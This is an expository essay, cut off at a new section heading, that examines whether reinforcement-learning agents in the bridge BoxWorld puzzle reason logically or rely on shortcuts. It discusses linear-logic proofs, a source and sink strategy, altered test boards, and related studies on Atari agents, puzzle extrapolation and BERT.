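Those patterns can be turned into an explicit strategy. Suppose we observe that a player follows such a strategy over a series of games and almost always wins by doing so. Clift and colleagues then count a component of the strategy as logical reasoning to the degree that its rules don't depend on the particulars of the game. For example, the rule "if every A is a B and every B is a C, then every A is a C" works whether the players are arguing about triangles or taxes. The rule "mention the time he lost to his brother" might work very well against one opponent,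 but it depends on who is playing.

The definition refers to a series of games because a single game is weak evidence of reasoning. If a person applied deduction rules correctly in only one of a thousand attempts to prove similar mathematical statements, we would not say they were reasoning, even though that one proof would look like reasoning on its own. Clift and colleagues also reject requiring a correct application of the rules every time, because human mathematicians make mistakes and nobody would meet that standard.

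They don't specify how often counts as "almost always." In bridge BoxWorld, only half of the boards have a bridge, and a player can't lose on the others, so any threshold should apply only to the boards with a bridge. An agent that wins 85% of all boards wins only 70% of the boards with a bridge.

### The agent as a prover

To apply this definition to a trained agent, Clift and colleagues use game semantics, a branch of logic that treats a proof as a strategy in a game between a prover and a refuter. The environment supplies a goal $G$ and hypotheses $\Gamma$ that are sufficient to prove it. Logicians write that $G$ is provable from $\Gamma$ as the sequent $\Gamma \vdash G$.

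The agent is the prover, and its actions build the proof. The environment is the refuter. It gives a positive reward for a finished proof and a negative one when the agent commits to a line of proof that cannot succeed, for instance by opening the bridge. The training process takes the place of Aristotle's observer because it adjusts the network to predict which actions lead to success from a given position.

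If the trained agent wins almost every episode, its weights are by definition an implicit strategy for proving such sequents. An agent that relies on a shortcut also meets this definition, provided the shortcut wins nearly all the time on the training boards. So Clift and colleagues still have to ask whether an agent with an implicit strategy is reasoning.

The comparison with argument games is also imperfect because bridge BoxWorld doesn't select boards that expose an agent's weaknesses. Clift and colleagues note that a prover can win a particular game without having a proof. For example, if a claim consists of two propositions and the prover can prove only one, the prover still wins if the refuter happens to ask for that one. Playing according to a proof is the only strategy guaranteed to win, but this guarantee depends on a refuter who might ask for anything. Bridge BoxWorld generates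 boards at random, so an agent that fails only on a rare kind of board will rarely lose, and training will do little to correct the failure.

### A proof that uses up its premises

Linear logic, which Girard introduced in 1987, has its own symbols for premises that can be used only once. The formula $B \multimap C$ means we can give up $B$ to get $C$, and $X \otimes Y$ means we have $X$ and $Y$ together.

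Take the sample board of type (3, 2, 5) again, with letters in place of colours. The upper path has the keys $A$, $B$ and $C$ (green, orange and dark green), and the lower path has $D$, $E$ and $F$ (magenta, purple and blue). The loose keys are $A$ and $D$. The ordinary boxes, the bridge and the Gem are:

$$A \multimap B, \quad B \multimap C, \quad D \multimap E, \quad E \multimap F, \quad B \multimap E, \quad C \otimes F \multimap G$$

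The bridge, $B \multimap E$, is a trap only because opening it uses up $B$. If the arrows were ordinary implications, the bridge would be harmless, because a player with $B$ could derive $E$ and still derive $C$.

Clift and colleagues write each of these items as a sequent. The loose key is $\vdash A$, with nothing on the left because the player needs nothing to get it. The box $B \multimap C$ becomes $B \vdash C$, and the Gem becomes $C \otimes F \vdash G$. If the player is holding other keys when they open a box, those keys appear on both sides. For example, opening $D \multimap E$ while holding $C$ gives $C \otimes D \vdash C \otimes E$. Clift and colleagues suggest thinking of the proof of this sequent as the algorithm that updates the inventory.

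A rule called cut joins the steps together. From $\vdash X$ and $X \vdash Y$, it gives $\vdash Y$. Here is the proof for a player who completes the upper path and then the lower one:

| Action | Sequent for the action | Result after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the loose key $A$ | $\vdash A$ | $\vdash A$ |
| Open $A \multimap B$ | $A \vdash B$ | $\vdash B$ |
| Open $B \multimap C$ | $B \vdash C$ | $\vdash C$ |
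| Pick up the loose key $D$ | $C \vdash C \otimes D$ | $\vdash C \otimes D$ |
| Open $D \multimap E$ | $C \otimes D \vdash C \otimes E$ | $\vdash C \otimes E$ |
| Open $E \multimap F$ | $C \otimes E \vdash C \otimes F$ | $\vdash C \otimes F$ |
| Open the Gem | $C \otimes F \vdash G$ | $\vdash G$ |

If the player opened the bridge at the third step, the result would be $\vdash E$, and no sequence of cuts leads from there to $C \otimes F$.

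Linear logic normally requires a proof to use every hypothesis exactly once, so if the bridge were a hypothesis, a player who left it unopened wouldn't have proved $G$. Clift and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each item on the board as a small proof that is already available. The player's full proof combines only the proofs for the keys they picked up and the boxes they opened.

### Winning by a correct proof without reasoning

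The same recipe turns any winning episode into a proof, regardless of how the agent chose which boxes to open. It takes the sequence of boxes the agent opened and the inventory at each opening, then joins the corresponding proofs using the cut rule.

Suppose an agent opens any box it has a key for, choosing at random when there are two. On the board above, its only choice is between $B \multimap C$ and $B \multimap E$, so it wins half the time. Each time it wins, the recipe produces a valid proof that the Gem is obtainable. A player who had worked out where the bridge was and opened the boxes in the same order would produce the same proof. On boards without a bridge, the random agent would produce a valid proof every time.

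The translation into linear logic is therefore good evidence that the *puzzle* has a logical structure, and it defines exactly what counts as a correct solution. But any agent that wins produces a correct solution, so to find out whether this agent reasons, we need to know how it avoids the bridge.

### Finding the bridge from a source and a sink

Clift and colleagues give one example of a strategy that would meet their standard. Two boxes form a source if they have the same lock colour but different keys, and a sink if they have the same key colour but different locks. In either case, one of the two boxes must be the bridge, so a player who sees both a source and a sink can locate the bridge.

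This works because the two solution paths share no colours and, without a bridge, each colour appears on one lock and one key. A bridge adds a second lock of some colour from the upper path and a second key of some colour from the lower path. So if two boxes share a lock colour or a key colour, one of them must be the extra box.

On the example board, the only repeated lock colour is $B$, so the source is $\{B \multimap C,\ B \multimap E\}$. The only repeated key colour is $E$, so the sink is $\{D \multimap E,\ B \multimap E\}$. The board's only bridge must belong to both pairs, so it is $B \multimap E$, the only box they share.

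The source alone narrows the choice to two boxes, but neither looks like a dead end, because $C$ opens a lock on the Gem and $E$ opens a box on the way to the Gem. Using the sink as well leaves only one candidate. After that, the player can open any other box that fits a key in hand, because opening the bridge is the only move that can lose the game.

Clift and colleagues divide the strategy into perception, which is learning to recognise sources and sinks, and logical reasoning, which is combining a source with a sink to identify the bridge. A network could be excellent at perception and still not reason. For example, it might detect every repeated colour on the board and then choose between the source's two boxes using a heuristic that usually works.

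### Pairs that include a loose key or the Gem

Both pairs on the example board consist of ordinary boxes, but a bridge can also start from the colour of one of the Gem's locks or contain a key of the same colour as a loose key. Clift and colleagues explicitly count loose keys and the Gem as boxes when they translate boards into proofs, and the source and sink strategy needs the same convention.

If the bridge were $C \multimap E$ instead, the colour $C$ would appear on the bridge's lock and on one of the Gem's locks, so the source would be the bridge and the Gem. Since the Gem can't be the bridge, the player could identify the bridge from the source alone. If the bridge were $B \multimap D$, the sink would be the bridge and the loose key $D$. This requires treating "no lock" as a different lock colour from $B$, because a loose key has no lock. The loose key can't be the bridge either, so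 the player could identify the bridge from the sink alone.

These cases are common in training. On boards of length 1, the source always includes the Gem and the sink always includes a loose key. Both pairs consist of ordinary boxes in only one of the four bridge types of length 2 and four of the nine of length 3. If the solution length and the two ends of the bridge are independent draws, that comes to

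$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(0 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{4}{9}\right) \approx 0.23$$

of the boards with a bridge, or about 12% of all boards. Only on these boards does a player need to combine a source with a sink, which is the step that Clift and colleagues single out as logical. On the other boards with a bridge, it is enough to notice one repeated colour and know that loose keys and the Gem are safe. This still involves a small inference (one of these two is the bridge, and it isn't the Gem), but a much easier one. An agent could win most of its games without ever learning to combine the pairs.

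The Gem also looks like a sink, which is defined as two boxes with the same key and different locks. Its two locks appear on the board as two lock tiles, one above the other, with a white tile to the left of each, just as two boxes with white keys would. In the conference version of the paper, Clift and colleagues give the pair of links leading to the Gem as an example of a sink, then immediately state that one member of every source or sink is the bridge. Neither of the Gem's locks is the bridge, so the statement is true only if the Gem counts as a single box. A network that detected sinks purely by colour would find one at the Gem on every board and would have to learn to ignore it.

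The strategy may also need more rules in the middle of a game, because the agent has no memory and has to find the bridge from the current board. Suppose that opened boxes disappear and that the player completes the lower path first. Opening $D \multimap E$ removes the sink from the board, although the key $E$ in the inventory could substitute for it. Opening $E \multimap F$ then uses up that key. The source remains, and the player still has to choose between $B \multimap C$ and $B \multimap E$, but nothing on the board has an $E$ lock anymore, so the bridge has become a dead end of the kind found in ordinary BoxWorld. A memoryless player who follows the strategy exactly would need another rule for this position, or would have to complete the upper path first.

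If a network follows the strategy, what it should contain at a given step depends on which boxes the player has already opened. Failing to find a sink in the network late in an episode might therefore only mean that the sink is no longer there.

### Which rules count as logical

Probably the biggest difficulty with the definition is that it doesn't clearly separate logical rules from rules about a particular domain. Clift and colleagues acknowledge that "there is not always a clear way to decide which rules are domain-specific". They list this as one of two obstacles to recognising logical reasoning in behaviour. The other is that a player's strategy is usually implicit.

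The source and sink strategy has three steps:

1. Notice that two boxes share a lock colour, and that two boxes share a key colour.
2. Infer that one member of each pair is the bridge.
3. Infer that the bridge is the box in both pairs.

Clift and colleagues call step 1 perceptual and step 3 logical. They don't classify step 2, which is hard to classify. Nothing about two orange locks looks like a trap, so the step isn't perception, but it relies on the two paths having no colours in common, so it isn't a general law of logic either. Step 3 also relies on a fact about the puzzle, namely that a board never has more than one bridge. With two bridges, a player might pair the source created by one with the sink created by the other, and the two pairs might have no box in common.

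One possible defence is that every proof needs premises, and the premises can be as specific as we like. "No board has more than one bridge" would be a premise, while "if the bridge is in both pairs, and only one box is in both pairs, then that box is the bridge" would be logic. I think this is the most natural way to draw the line, but it's not easy to apply to a network, because training doesn't store premises and rules of inference in separate places. A network trained only on boards with at most one bridge could pick the correct box directly from the repeated colours, without representing the premise.

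The phrase "particulars of the game" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to the colours and layout of a single board or to bridge BoxWorld as a whole. This makes little difference for Aristotle's contests, because each one may concern a different subject, and a rule that works in all of them must be fairly general. The difference is large in bridge BoxWorld, where training draws the colours from a set of 20 and arranges the boxes randomly. A rule like "never open an orange lock" is therefore useless, and any successful agent has to learn rules that are somewhat independent of the particular board. If that were enough for a rule to count as logical, all three steps above would qualify, and so would many rules that nobody would call reasoning. If the rules must be independent of bridge BoxWorld itself, only step 3 is a serious candidate, and only when we separate it from its premise.

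The second reading fits better with the authors' worry about "domain-specific" rules. On that reading, even complete success in finding the source and sink strategy would be evidence of only one short deduction, which would be interesting but much less than a general ability to reason.

### Matching the strategy to the network

A trained network doesn't come with a list of its rules, so Clift and colleagues need a way to connect an explicit strategy to the network's weights and activity. Their strict test is that if we found an *isomorphic* image of a logically correct explicit strategy in the network, we would have no reason to deny that the agent reasons. They think a more lenient test is generally more useful, which asks to what extent we can identify an *approximate homomorphic* image, and so to what degree reasoning governs the agent's behaviour.

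They don't spell out these terms mathematically, but the usual meanings give a reasonable idea of what they want. Let $s$ be a state of the explicit strategy, such as "the source is this pair and the sink is that pair", and let $f(s)$ be the state after the next step, such as "the bridge is this box". Let $g$ be the corresponding step of the network's computation. A homomorphism is a map $h$ from states of the strategy to patterns of activity in the network such that

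$$h(f(s)) = g(h(s))$$

This means we get the same pattern whether we take a step in the strategy and then look up the matching pattern, or look up the pattern first and then run the network for one step. In an isomorphism, different states also have different patterns, so each pattern identifies a single state. A homomorphism can give several states the same pattern, and if it is only approximate, the two orders can sometimes lead to different patterns.

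For example, a network might store only the facts that $B$ is the repeated lock colour on the example board and $E$ is the repeated key colour. It would then no longer represent $B \multimap C$ and $D \multimap E$, the members of the source and the sink that are not the bridge, but it could still find the bridge by looking for the box with a $B$ lock and an $E$ key. The network's computation could be a homomorphic image of the strategy, but not an isomorphic one.

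It isn't obvious that such a network would be reasoning. The explicit strategy is to consider two candidates from the source and eliminate one using the sink, but the network never represents the candidates. It detects two features and picks the box that has both. Someone could reasonably describe that as an efficient way to carry out the deduction, or as pattern recognition that makes the deduction unnecessary. The network passes the lenient test either way, provided the steps correspond.

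In the extreme case, a homomorphism could map every state of the strategy to the same pattern, and the equation would hold as long as the network left that pattern unchanged. So a match is informative only if it preserves the distinctions that determine the agent's moves, and finding a map that fits is not enough to test this.

The strict test also can't rule out reasoning. Finding an isomorphic image would be a reason to credit the agent with reasoning, but if none is found, the agent might still be following a different correct strategy. Source and sink is only one example of a correct strategy, and Clift and colleagues don't claim that every reasoning agent must use it.

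### The verdict in 2019

Clift and colleagues concluded that the simplicial agent had learned to use its 2-simplicial attention. They did not identify a homomorphic image of a logically correct strategy in the network, and they left open whether the agent performs logical reasoning.

They had examined only the attention shown in visualised rollouts (recordings of complete episodes), mainly of one agent. A network could, for instance, compute the repeated lock colour in its dense layers, and an attention plot might not show this.

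Step 18, which they analysed in most detail, doesn't look like the source and sink strategy. According to the conference version, one of the two virtual entities attended strongly to a lock, and the other to the corresponding key. If that lock and key belong to the same box, as their neighbouring positions suggest, the three-way relation connects one box to the Gem's bottom lock. But on a board of type (3, 2, 5), the source and the sink both consist of ordinary boxes, not the Gem. The relation therefore isn't one of the pairs that locate the bridge, though it might still help the agent or pass on the result of a deduction made elsewhere in the network.

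Clift and colleagues proposed "logic probes" for a more thorough search but didn't build them. A natural start would be one probe for whether a given box belongs to a source and another for whether it belongs to a sink. If both succeeded, the next step would be to check whether the network combines the two facts.

The conference version doesn't report a more favourable result in its main text, but its abstract still describes the 2-simplicial Transformer (the network design with the added attention) as "a useful inductive bias for logical reasoning". An inductive bias is a built-in tendency to learn some kinds of solution more easily than others. The evidence is that the simplicial agent performs better on a puzzle with a logical structure, but it could do so without solving the puzzle by reasoning.

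The main text also narrows the aim of the analysis to establishing that the agent has learned to use 2-simplicial attention and giving some intuition for why three-way relations are useful. The published discussion is a little more cautious as well. In 2019, Clift and colleagues wrote that they had shown the new design to be superior to a purely relational one in this kind of environment. They now call their results "preliminary evidence" that the design is useful, and add that the agent's performance involves predicting three-way relations "in a meaningful way". This claim is about which relations the network uses, and it could be true whether the agent deduces where the bridge is or has learned a shortcut.

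## Shortcuts, and puzzles that expose them

If an agent avoids bridges by deduction, it should still avoid them when the boards change but the rules of the puzzle don't. If it relies on a shortcut, the shortcut should fail on at least one valid board. Testing the agent on altered puzzles therefore looks like a more direct way to catch a shortcut than inspecting its attention or searching its weights for a strategy, and it doesn't require a definition of reasoning.

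Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, go further and call altering the environment the only way to show explicitly that an agent relies on shortcuts. In the video game Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Trained agents played worse when researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved, because they had been using its paddle to locate the ball. Saliency maps would not have made this shortcut clear, since they highlight the ball and both paddles, and a viewer would naturally conclude that the agent tracks the ball.

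"The only way" seems too strong, since patching the agent's internals could reveal the same dependence. Still, the saliency map was misleading, unlike the altered game. Choosing the alterations is difficult because many altered puzzles are just as easy for an agent with a shortcut as for one that reasons.

### Longer solutions and unfamiliar boxes

Zambaldi and colleagues trained their BoxWorld agents on levels with one to four boxes on the solution path and up to four distractor branches. They then tested the agents, without further training, on levels with solution paths of 6, 8 and 10 boxes. The agent with attention solved more than 88% of the levels at each length. The control agent, which had no attention, solved 5% of the levels with 6 boxes and none of the longer ones.

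They also tested levels that required a key-lock combination that had appeared only on distractor paths in training. The agent with attention solved 97% of these, and the control agent solved 13%.

The results on longer levels rule out memorised sequences of moves and any procedure that stops working after four boxes. The drop from over 98% in training to somewhere above 88% could have happened even if the agent's method worked just as well, because longer levels give it more chances to make a mistake. An agent that wins 98% of levels averaging two and a half boxes, and is equally reliable at every box, would win about 92% of levels with ten boxes.

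The result on unfamiliar combinations rules out a different shortcut, which is to learn from colours alone which boxes lead to the Gem. In training, boxes with these combinations never led to it, and opening one always brought a penalty, so an agent using this shortcut would avoid the boxes it now needed. The control agent's 13% is roughly what we'd expect from such an agent, although it was also weak on ordinary levels, where it solved less than 75%.

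Neither test requires a deeper deduction than training did. A longer solution requires more decisions of the same difficulty. When distractor branches are one box long, the wrong box contains a key that opens nothing, so a player who only checks whether each key opens something will win at any solution length. When the branches are three boxes long, the player has to look further ahead, but no further on a ten-box level than on a four-box level.

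A better test of deduction would be to train an agent on one-box branches and test it on three-box branches. An agent that follows chains of boxes might solve these if it had enough attention blocks, while an agent that uses the one-step check would have to guess. Zambaldi and colleagues trained agents on each kind of branch but don't report testing whether agents trained on one could handle the other.

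They also don't state how many distractor branches the longer levels contained. On levels with none, a player who opens whatever lock fits wins every time. If the number of branches was equally likely to be anything from zero to four, and no two branches started from the same key, that player would win only

$$\tfrac{1}{5}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{16}\right) \approx 0.39$$

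of the levels. The 88% would then be good evidence that the agent tells distractors from useful boxes.

Success on altered tasks can also vary a lot between training runs of the same agent. Zambaldi and colleagues trained agents to collect minerals with two soldiers in a StarCraft II mini-game, then tested them with five. The best run of the agent with attention transferred better than the control, but results varied widely between runs, and the advantage shrank in larger networks. A transfer test is therefore mainly evidence about the particular network tested, and less about its design.

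### The plateau in bridge BoxWorld

Clift and colleagues learned from one of the researchers behind the original BoxWorld experiments that every episode had ended after 120 steps, a limit the paper didn't mention. Early in training, such a limit fills the agent's experience with the first things it has to learn, like picking up the loose key, so it acts as a hidden curriculum. Clift and colleagues left it out because they wanted an agent design that could be expected to work on similar puzzles for which nobody has a suitable curriculum.

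Without the limit, their relational agent still learned ordinary BoxWorld, solving over 93% of puzzles after 2.35 billion steps. They then trained the four copies of each agent on bridge BoxWorld, where half of the boards had a bridge, for 5.5 billion steps or until performance stopped improving.

On average the simplicial agent did clearly better. It processed fewer frames per second in training, about 14,000 against 19,000, but according to the conference version it still converged in less wall-clock time. But both kinds of agent spent part of their training on a plateau at a win rate of 0.85.

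Some arithmetic suggests that a win rate of 0.85 does not reflect substantial progress on bridges. The table gives the win rates of four imaginary players, each with one more skill than the player above. These figures are calculated from the training set-up, not reported by Clift and colleagues. They assume independent draws and a coin toss wherever a player has to guess between the bridge and the correct box.

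| What the player can do | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Open boxes, but guess on every board with a bridge | 0.75 |
| Also win every board of type (1, 1, 2) | 0.83 |
| Also save for the Gem any key that fits it | 0.90 |
| Also finish one path before starting the other, and avoid dead ends | 0.95 |

Boards of type (1, 1, 2) make up a sixth of all boards. On these, both loose keys already fit the Gem, so the player doesn't have to open any other box. It is enough to pick up the two keys and walk to the Gem without stepping on the other lock. A player who does this, and wins half of the remaining boards with a bridge by guessing, has a win rate of

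$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{6} \approx 0.83$$

where the terms are the boards without a bridge, the boards of type (1, 1, 2), and the lucky guesses. So an agent can get very close to the plateau without ever detecting a bridge.

This fits the win rates that Clift and colleagues plotted for separate puzzle types. They found that both agents reached the plateau mainly by learning to solve type (1, 1, 2), and to a lesser degree by improving on all types with $b = 1$, where the bridge's lock has the same colour as one of the Gem's locks. A player who spends Gem keys only on the Gem wins every puzzle with $b = 1$, again without knowing which box is the bridge. An agent that had mastered type (1, 1, 2) and partly learned this habit would win between 83% and 90% of boards, and the plateau lies in that range.

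The last player in the table picks a loose key at random, follows its path until it holds a key to the Gem, and only then picks up the other loose key. On the second path, it refuses any box whose key would open nothing that is left or is already in hand. If the first path supplies the bridge's key colour, the bridge has become a dead end by the time the player could open it. If the second path supplies it, the player has to guess. This strategy wins three quarters of the boards that saving Gem keys doesn't already win, which brings the total to 95%. A 95% win rate would therefore not show that an agent had combined a source with a sink.

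Win rates for separate types are more informative. Clift and colleagues plot them for four types, testing the best agent of each kind on 100 games at various points in training. Two of these types are useful to compare. On type (3, 3, 6), the sink includes a loose key, so a player can identify the bridge from the sink alone. On type (3, 3, 5), a player who uses the source and the sink has to combine them. An agent that could only do the easier inference should win more often on (3, 3, 6) than on (3, 3, 5). Clift and colleagues don't discuss this comparison. With 100 games and a win rate near 0.8, the standard error is about 0.04, so only a fairly large gap would be detectable.

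### Rules that rival source and sink

An agent that won nearly every board, including the hard types, might not be using a source and a sink, because at least two other rules do as well or almost as well in training. To compare them, take the board of type (3, 2, 5) again. Its top path has the keys $A$, $B$ and $C$, its bottom path has $D$, $E$ and $F$, and its bridge is $B \multimap E$.

One rule comes from a footnote by Clift and colleagues. At the start of an episode, the bridge is the only box whose two colours each appear three times on the board. This is because the bridge adds a third $B$ and a third $E$, every other colour appears only twice, and no other box has both $B$ and $E$. A network could apply this rule by counting tiles of each colour, without representing any pair of boxes as candidates.

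Clift and colleagues point out that the rule is unreliable for an agent without memory, since colours disappear as the game goes on. By the time the player has to choose between $B \multimap C$ and $B \multimap E$, the $B$ key is in the inventory, and the rest of the board shows $B$ only twice. Counting the inventory as well fixes this. But if the player has already opened $E \multimap F$, the only $E$ left is the one in the bridge, and counting no longer helps. (The source and sink strategy has the same weakness.)

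The other rule exploits a regularity in the training boards. Clift and colleagues chose the two ends of the bridge at random, except that its lock colour always belongs to the top path. They don't discuss what an agent could do with this, but it allows a player to win without looking for the bridge. The player finishes the bottom path first, which is safe because no key from that path fits the bridge. After that, the bridge's key is useless. If it is $D$ or $E$, the locks it could have opened are gone, and if it is $F$, the player already holds one. So the player never loses a training board as long as they avoid boxes whose key opens no remaining lock or is already in hand.

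This rule works only if the player can tell which loose key starts the bottom path. The colours are random, so they can't show this. The position of the Gem's locks might show it, if the top path always ends at the Gem's top lock, but Clift and colleagues don't say whether it does. Anyone testing for this rule would first need to check that in the released code. The player would also have to trace a loose key forward through up to two boxes to see which of the Gem's locks it leads to, so the rule involves some looking ahead. If nothing on the board distinguishes the paths, the player must choose at random, which gives the 95% in the last row of the table above.

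### Boards that would separate the rules

All three rules lead to safe moves on training boards, so only boards that training never produced can distinguish them. The table shows how a player following each rule would act on four kinds of altered board. It assumes that players who use the source and sink, and those who count appearances, start with the path that contains the bridge's lock and include the inventory in what they see.

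| Altered board | Source and sink | Three appearances | Bottom path first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed bridge, with its lock on the bottom path | Avoids the bridge | Avoids the bridge | Guesses |
| Game joined halfway, with the bottom path finished | Guesses | Guesses | Avoids the bridge |
| Harmless extra box, a copy of $E \multimap F$ | Avoids the bridge | Can't single out the bridge | Guesses |
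| Longer paths | Avoids the bridge | Avoids the bridge | Avoids the bridge |

Reversing the bridge gives $E \multimap B$ instead of $B \multimap E$. A player who works through the bottom path and opens whatever fits will reach $E$ and find two locks for it. The dead-end check doesn't help, because $B$ still opens a box on the untouched top path. The other two rules treat the paths alike, so reversing the bridge doesn't affect them.

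If the top path does always end at the Gem's top lock, swapping the colours of the Gem's two locks is a simple way to make a reversed bridge. The swap changes two pixels and leaves the correct moves unchanged. An agent that won before the swap and lost after it would almost certainly have been relying on which path was which.

In the halfway game, the player holds $F$ and $B$, and the only boxes left are $B \multimap C$, the bridge and the Gem. The sink is gone and $E$ appears only once, so neither the source-and-sink strategy nor counting can determine the right choice. A player who finishes the bottom path first reaches this position in every game on a board of this type, and knows that $E$ now opens nothing. Winning from here would show that an agent has some way of recognising dead ends, but it could still use a source and a sink at the start of a game and check for dead ends only later.

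The copied box is the most useful of the four tests because it's the only one on which source and sink succeeds and both rivals fail. Adding a second $E \multimap F$ is harmless, since the player gets only one $E$ key from the bottom path and either copy turns it into $F$. The copies have the same lock and the same key, so they are neither a source nor a sink, and the original source and sink still pick out the bridge. Counting fails because there are now four $E$ tiles and three $F$ tiles. A rule that requires exactly three appearances picks out no box, and one that requires at least three picks out both copies along with the bridge. Finishing the bottom path first also fails, because the unopened copy leaves an $E$ lock on the board, so the bridge's key no longer looks useless.

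The training boards have just enough room for this test. Each has nine places for keys, and a board of length 3 with a bridge uses eight of them for two loose keys, four ordinary boxes, the bridge and the Gem.

Longer paths, the alteration that Zambaldi and colleagues used, can't distinguish between the three rules. They might still expose an agent that had learned each of the fourteen puzzle types separately. But a board of length 4 with a bridge needs ten places, so the test requires a bigger board or a tighter layout, and either would alter what the agent sees.

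Clift and colleagues report none of these four tests. All their win rates come from the kinds of board the agents trained on. Even results from all four tests would rule out only the rules that someone had thought to write down, and a trained network may follow many small rules that have no simple description. The tests would take little effort to run, though, and a failure on the exchanged locks or the copied box would be more informative than another attention plot.

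### Agents that fail at easier games

Some deep reinforcement learning agents have played a game very well and then failed after a small change to it. Such a failure is often hard to interpret, because the change may have made the game harder, and people might fail too. Delfosse and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by making games easier.

They built more than 200 variations of Atari games, most of them simplifications, by overwriting values in the game's memory while it runs. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stand still. In one version of Kangaroo, the monkeys and falling coconuts are gone. In one version of Pong, the opponent stops moving once it has returned the ball, so the agent can't use the opponent's paddle to predict where the ball is going when it needs to.

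Over 120 people, recruited through an online platform, tested whether the changes make the games easier. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, then played a variation for 15. Across 15 games, people's scores on the variation rose a lot in 11 and noticeably in 2. They fell slightly in Bankheist and more clearly in MsPacman, where the variation was a new maze.

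The trained agents did far worse on the same 15 variations. Delfosse and colleagues tested six deep reinforcement learning methods, using at least three evaluation seeds per agent and 30 episodes per game, and most scores dropped severely. IMPALA, the training method behind both BoxWorld agents, did best, though with a different network here. Its score fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games. Averaged over a larger set of variations, it still scored above expert human level, so "fails" here often means a large drop from a very high starting score.

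Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently learn shortcuts. The Pong variation supports this well, because it removes a specific cue that an agent could have relied on. The Freeway variation is less clear evidence, because an agent that had learned to predict where moving cars will be might do badly when no car moves just because it had never encountered a stationary one. That would be a failure to generalise, but to call it a shortcut we would also have to identify what the shortcut was.

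These agents also needed general rules less than the BoxWorld agents did, because each trained on a single game with fixed rules and much the same screen every time, whereas BoxWorld generates a new board for every episode. The Atari results therefore don't predict how the simplicial agent would do on a reversed bridge, but they show that an agent can score very high in training while depending heavily on details that a person would ignore.

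### Extrapolating to larger logic puzzles

In *Beyond Interpolation*, Grillo, Toccaceli and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation on puzzles closer to BoxWorld. They trained agents by reinforcement learning on six logic puzzles (Light Up, Loopy, Mosaic, Net, Tents and Unruly), then tested them on puzzles up to 16 times larger.

An ordinary network often can't accept a larger puzzle as input, so the agent receives each puzzle as a graph. In Loopy, for example, the player draws a closed loop along grid lines, and some cells contain a number showing how many of their sides the loop uses. Each line segment becomes a node where the agent can act, and each cell becomes a node that stores any number in the cell and whether the current drawing violates it. A graph neural network then passes messages between neighbouring nodes, applying the same learned function everywhere, so it can also accept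 a larger puzzle, which only adds more nodes of the same kinds.

For each puzzle, they trained on the smallest size with at least 40,000 different instances, using three random seeds. They report that their approach generalises better than existing methods, and that the network's design, the reward scheme and recurrence (reusing the same computation over several steps) all affect how well an agent extrapolates. They chose which version of each trained network to keep by testing the versions on puzzles one size larger than in training. This is a reasonable way to find a network that extrapolates, but some of the extrapolation therefore comes from the selection.

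Success on larger puzzles is good evidence against memorised solutions, but much weaker evidence against shortcuts that use only a small neighbourhood. Each node's surroundings look the same at every puzzle size, so a local rule of thumb scales up as easily as a local deduction. Success on BoxWorld puzzles with longer solutions is similarly weak evidence against such shortcuts, because a one-step check for useless keys works at any length.

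Grillo and colleagues also used only puzzles that the player can still solve after any sequence of moves. Bridge BoxWorld would not qualify, because opening the bridge is irreversible. In Loopy, an agent can draw a wrong line, notice the broken constraint and erase it. The simplicial agent in Bridge BoxWorld has to be right before it acts, so good extrapolation on these six puzzles is weak evidence of whether an agent can find a trap in advance.

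### When perception fails first

An agent might have a sound method for combining a source with a sink but fail on an altered board because it no longer recognises the source, just as a person who reasons well can fail a logic puzzle in dim light. Clift and colleagues' division of the strategy into perception and logical reasoning allows for this. If perception fails first, the failure is not evidence about the reasoning that follows.

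People's scores dropped on the new MsPacman maze, but this doesn't show that they can't reason, because reasoners don't always transfer well. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that tiredness may have contributed, or that people had learned safe routes that didn't work in the new maze.

Delfosse and colleagues also tested agents that start from a list of objects and their properties, or from a simplified image of the objects, instead of raw pixels. Changes of colour had very little effect on these agents, so part of the ordinary agents' trouble was probably perceptual. But most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in score. The best of the object-based agents, which choose their moves with decision trees, lost less than 30% of their score in 9 of the 15 games, but did much worse in some of the others.

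An older result from language models avoids the issue of perception almost entirely. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on small logic problems. Each problem gave some facts and some if-then rules, and asked whether a statement followed. The researchers generated problems in more than one way, using the same vocabulary and format. BERT was nearly perfect on new problems generated the same way as its training problems, but did much worse on problems generated differently.

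Neither unfamiliar symbols nor a lack of capacity can explain that failure. The problems contained no unfamiliar symbols, and Zhang and colleagues constructed weights with which BERT would solve every problem of this kind. They concluded that BERT had learned statistical features that go along with the right answer, such as the number of rules. A statement is more likely to follow when there are more rules to derive it from. The result clearly shows that a network can learn something else even when it could represent the correct method, but BERT is small and old by now, so this is only weak evidence about what current language models can do.

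For BoxWorld, the best protection against the perceptual reply is to build altered boards from familiar parts. Exchanging the colours of the Gem's locks does this, since the agent has seen every colour and position on the new board many times. Longer paths don't give the same protection, because they need a larger board, which also changes the attention weights. Suppose an entity's query scores one key 4 points higher than all the others. With 40 entities, the attention weight on that key is about 0.58, and with 80 entities it falls to about 0.41. An agent could lose on the larger board because the same information gets less weight, even though its method for finding bridges is intact.

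A control board also helps. For the copied box, this would be the same board with the copy but without the bridge. An agent confused by two identical boxes should play badly there as well, perhaps by wandering about or ignoring keys. If it collects the Gem as quickly as usual on the control board, but opens the bridge much more often than usual when there is one, then the problem is how it chooses between boxes. A probe could narrow this down further by testing whether the network's activity still contains the repeated lock colour and the repeated key colour. If it contains both and the agent still opens the bridge, the agent has failed at the step that Clift and colleagues call logical.

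## When a match between a network and a strategy is meaningful

Clift and colleagues wanted to find an approximate homomorphic image of a correct strategy "in the weights and dynamics" of the agent's network, but they gave no procedure for checking a proposed image. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a complicated one, provides such a procedure. We change the part of the network that is supposed to represent one step of the strategy, then check whether the output changes as it would if the network followed the strategy.

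### Swapping one value between two runs

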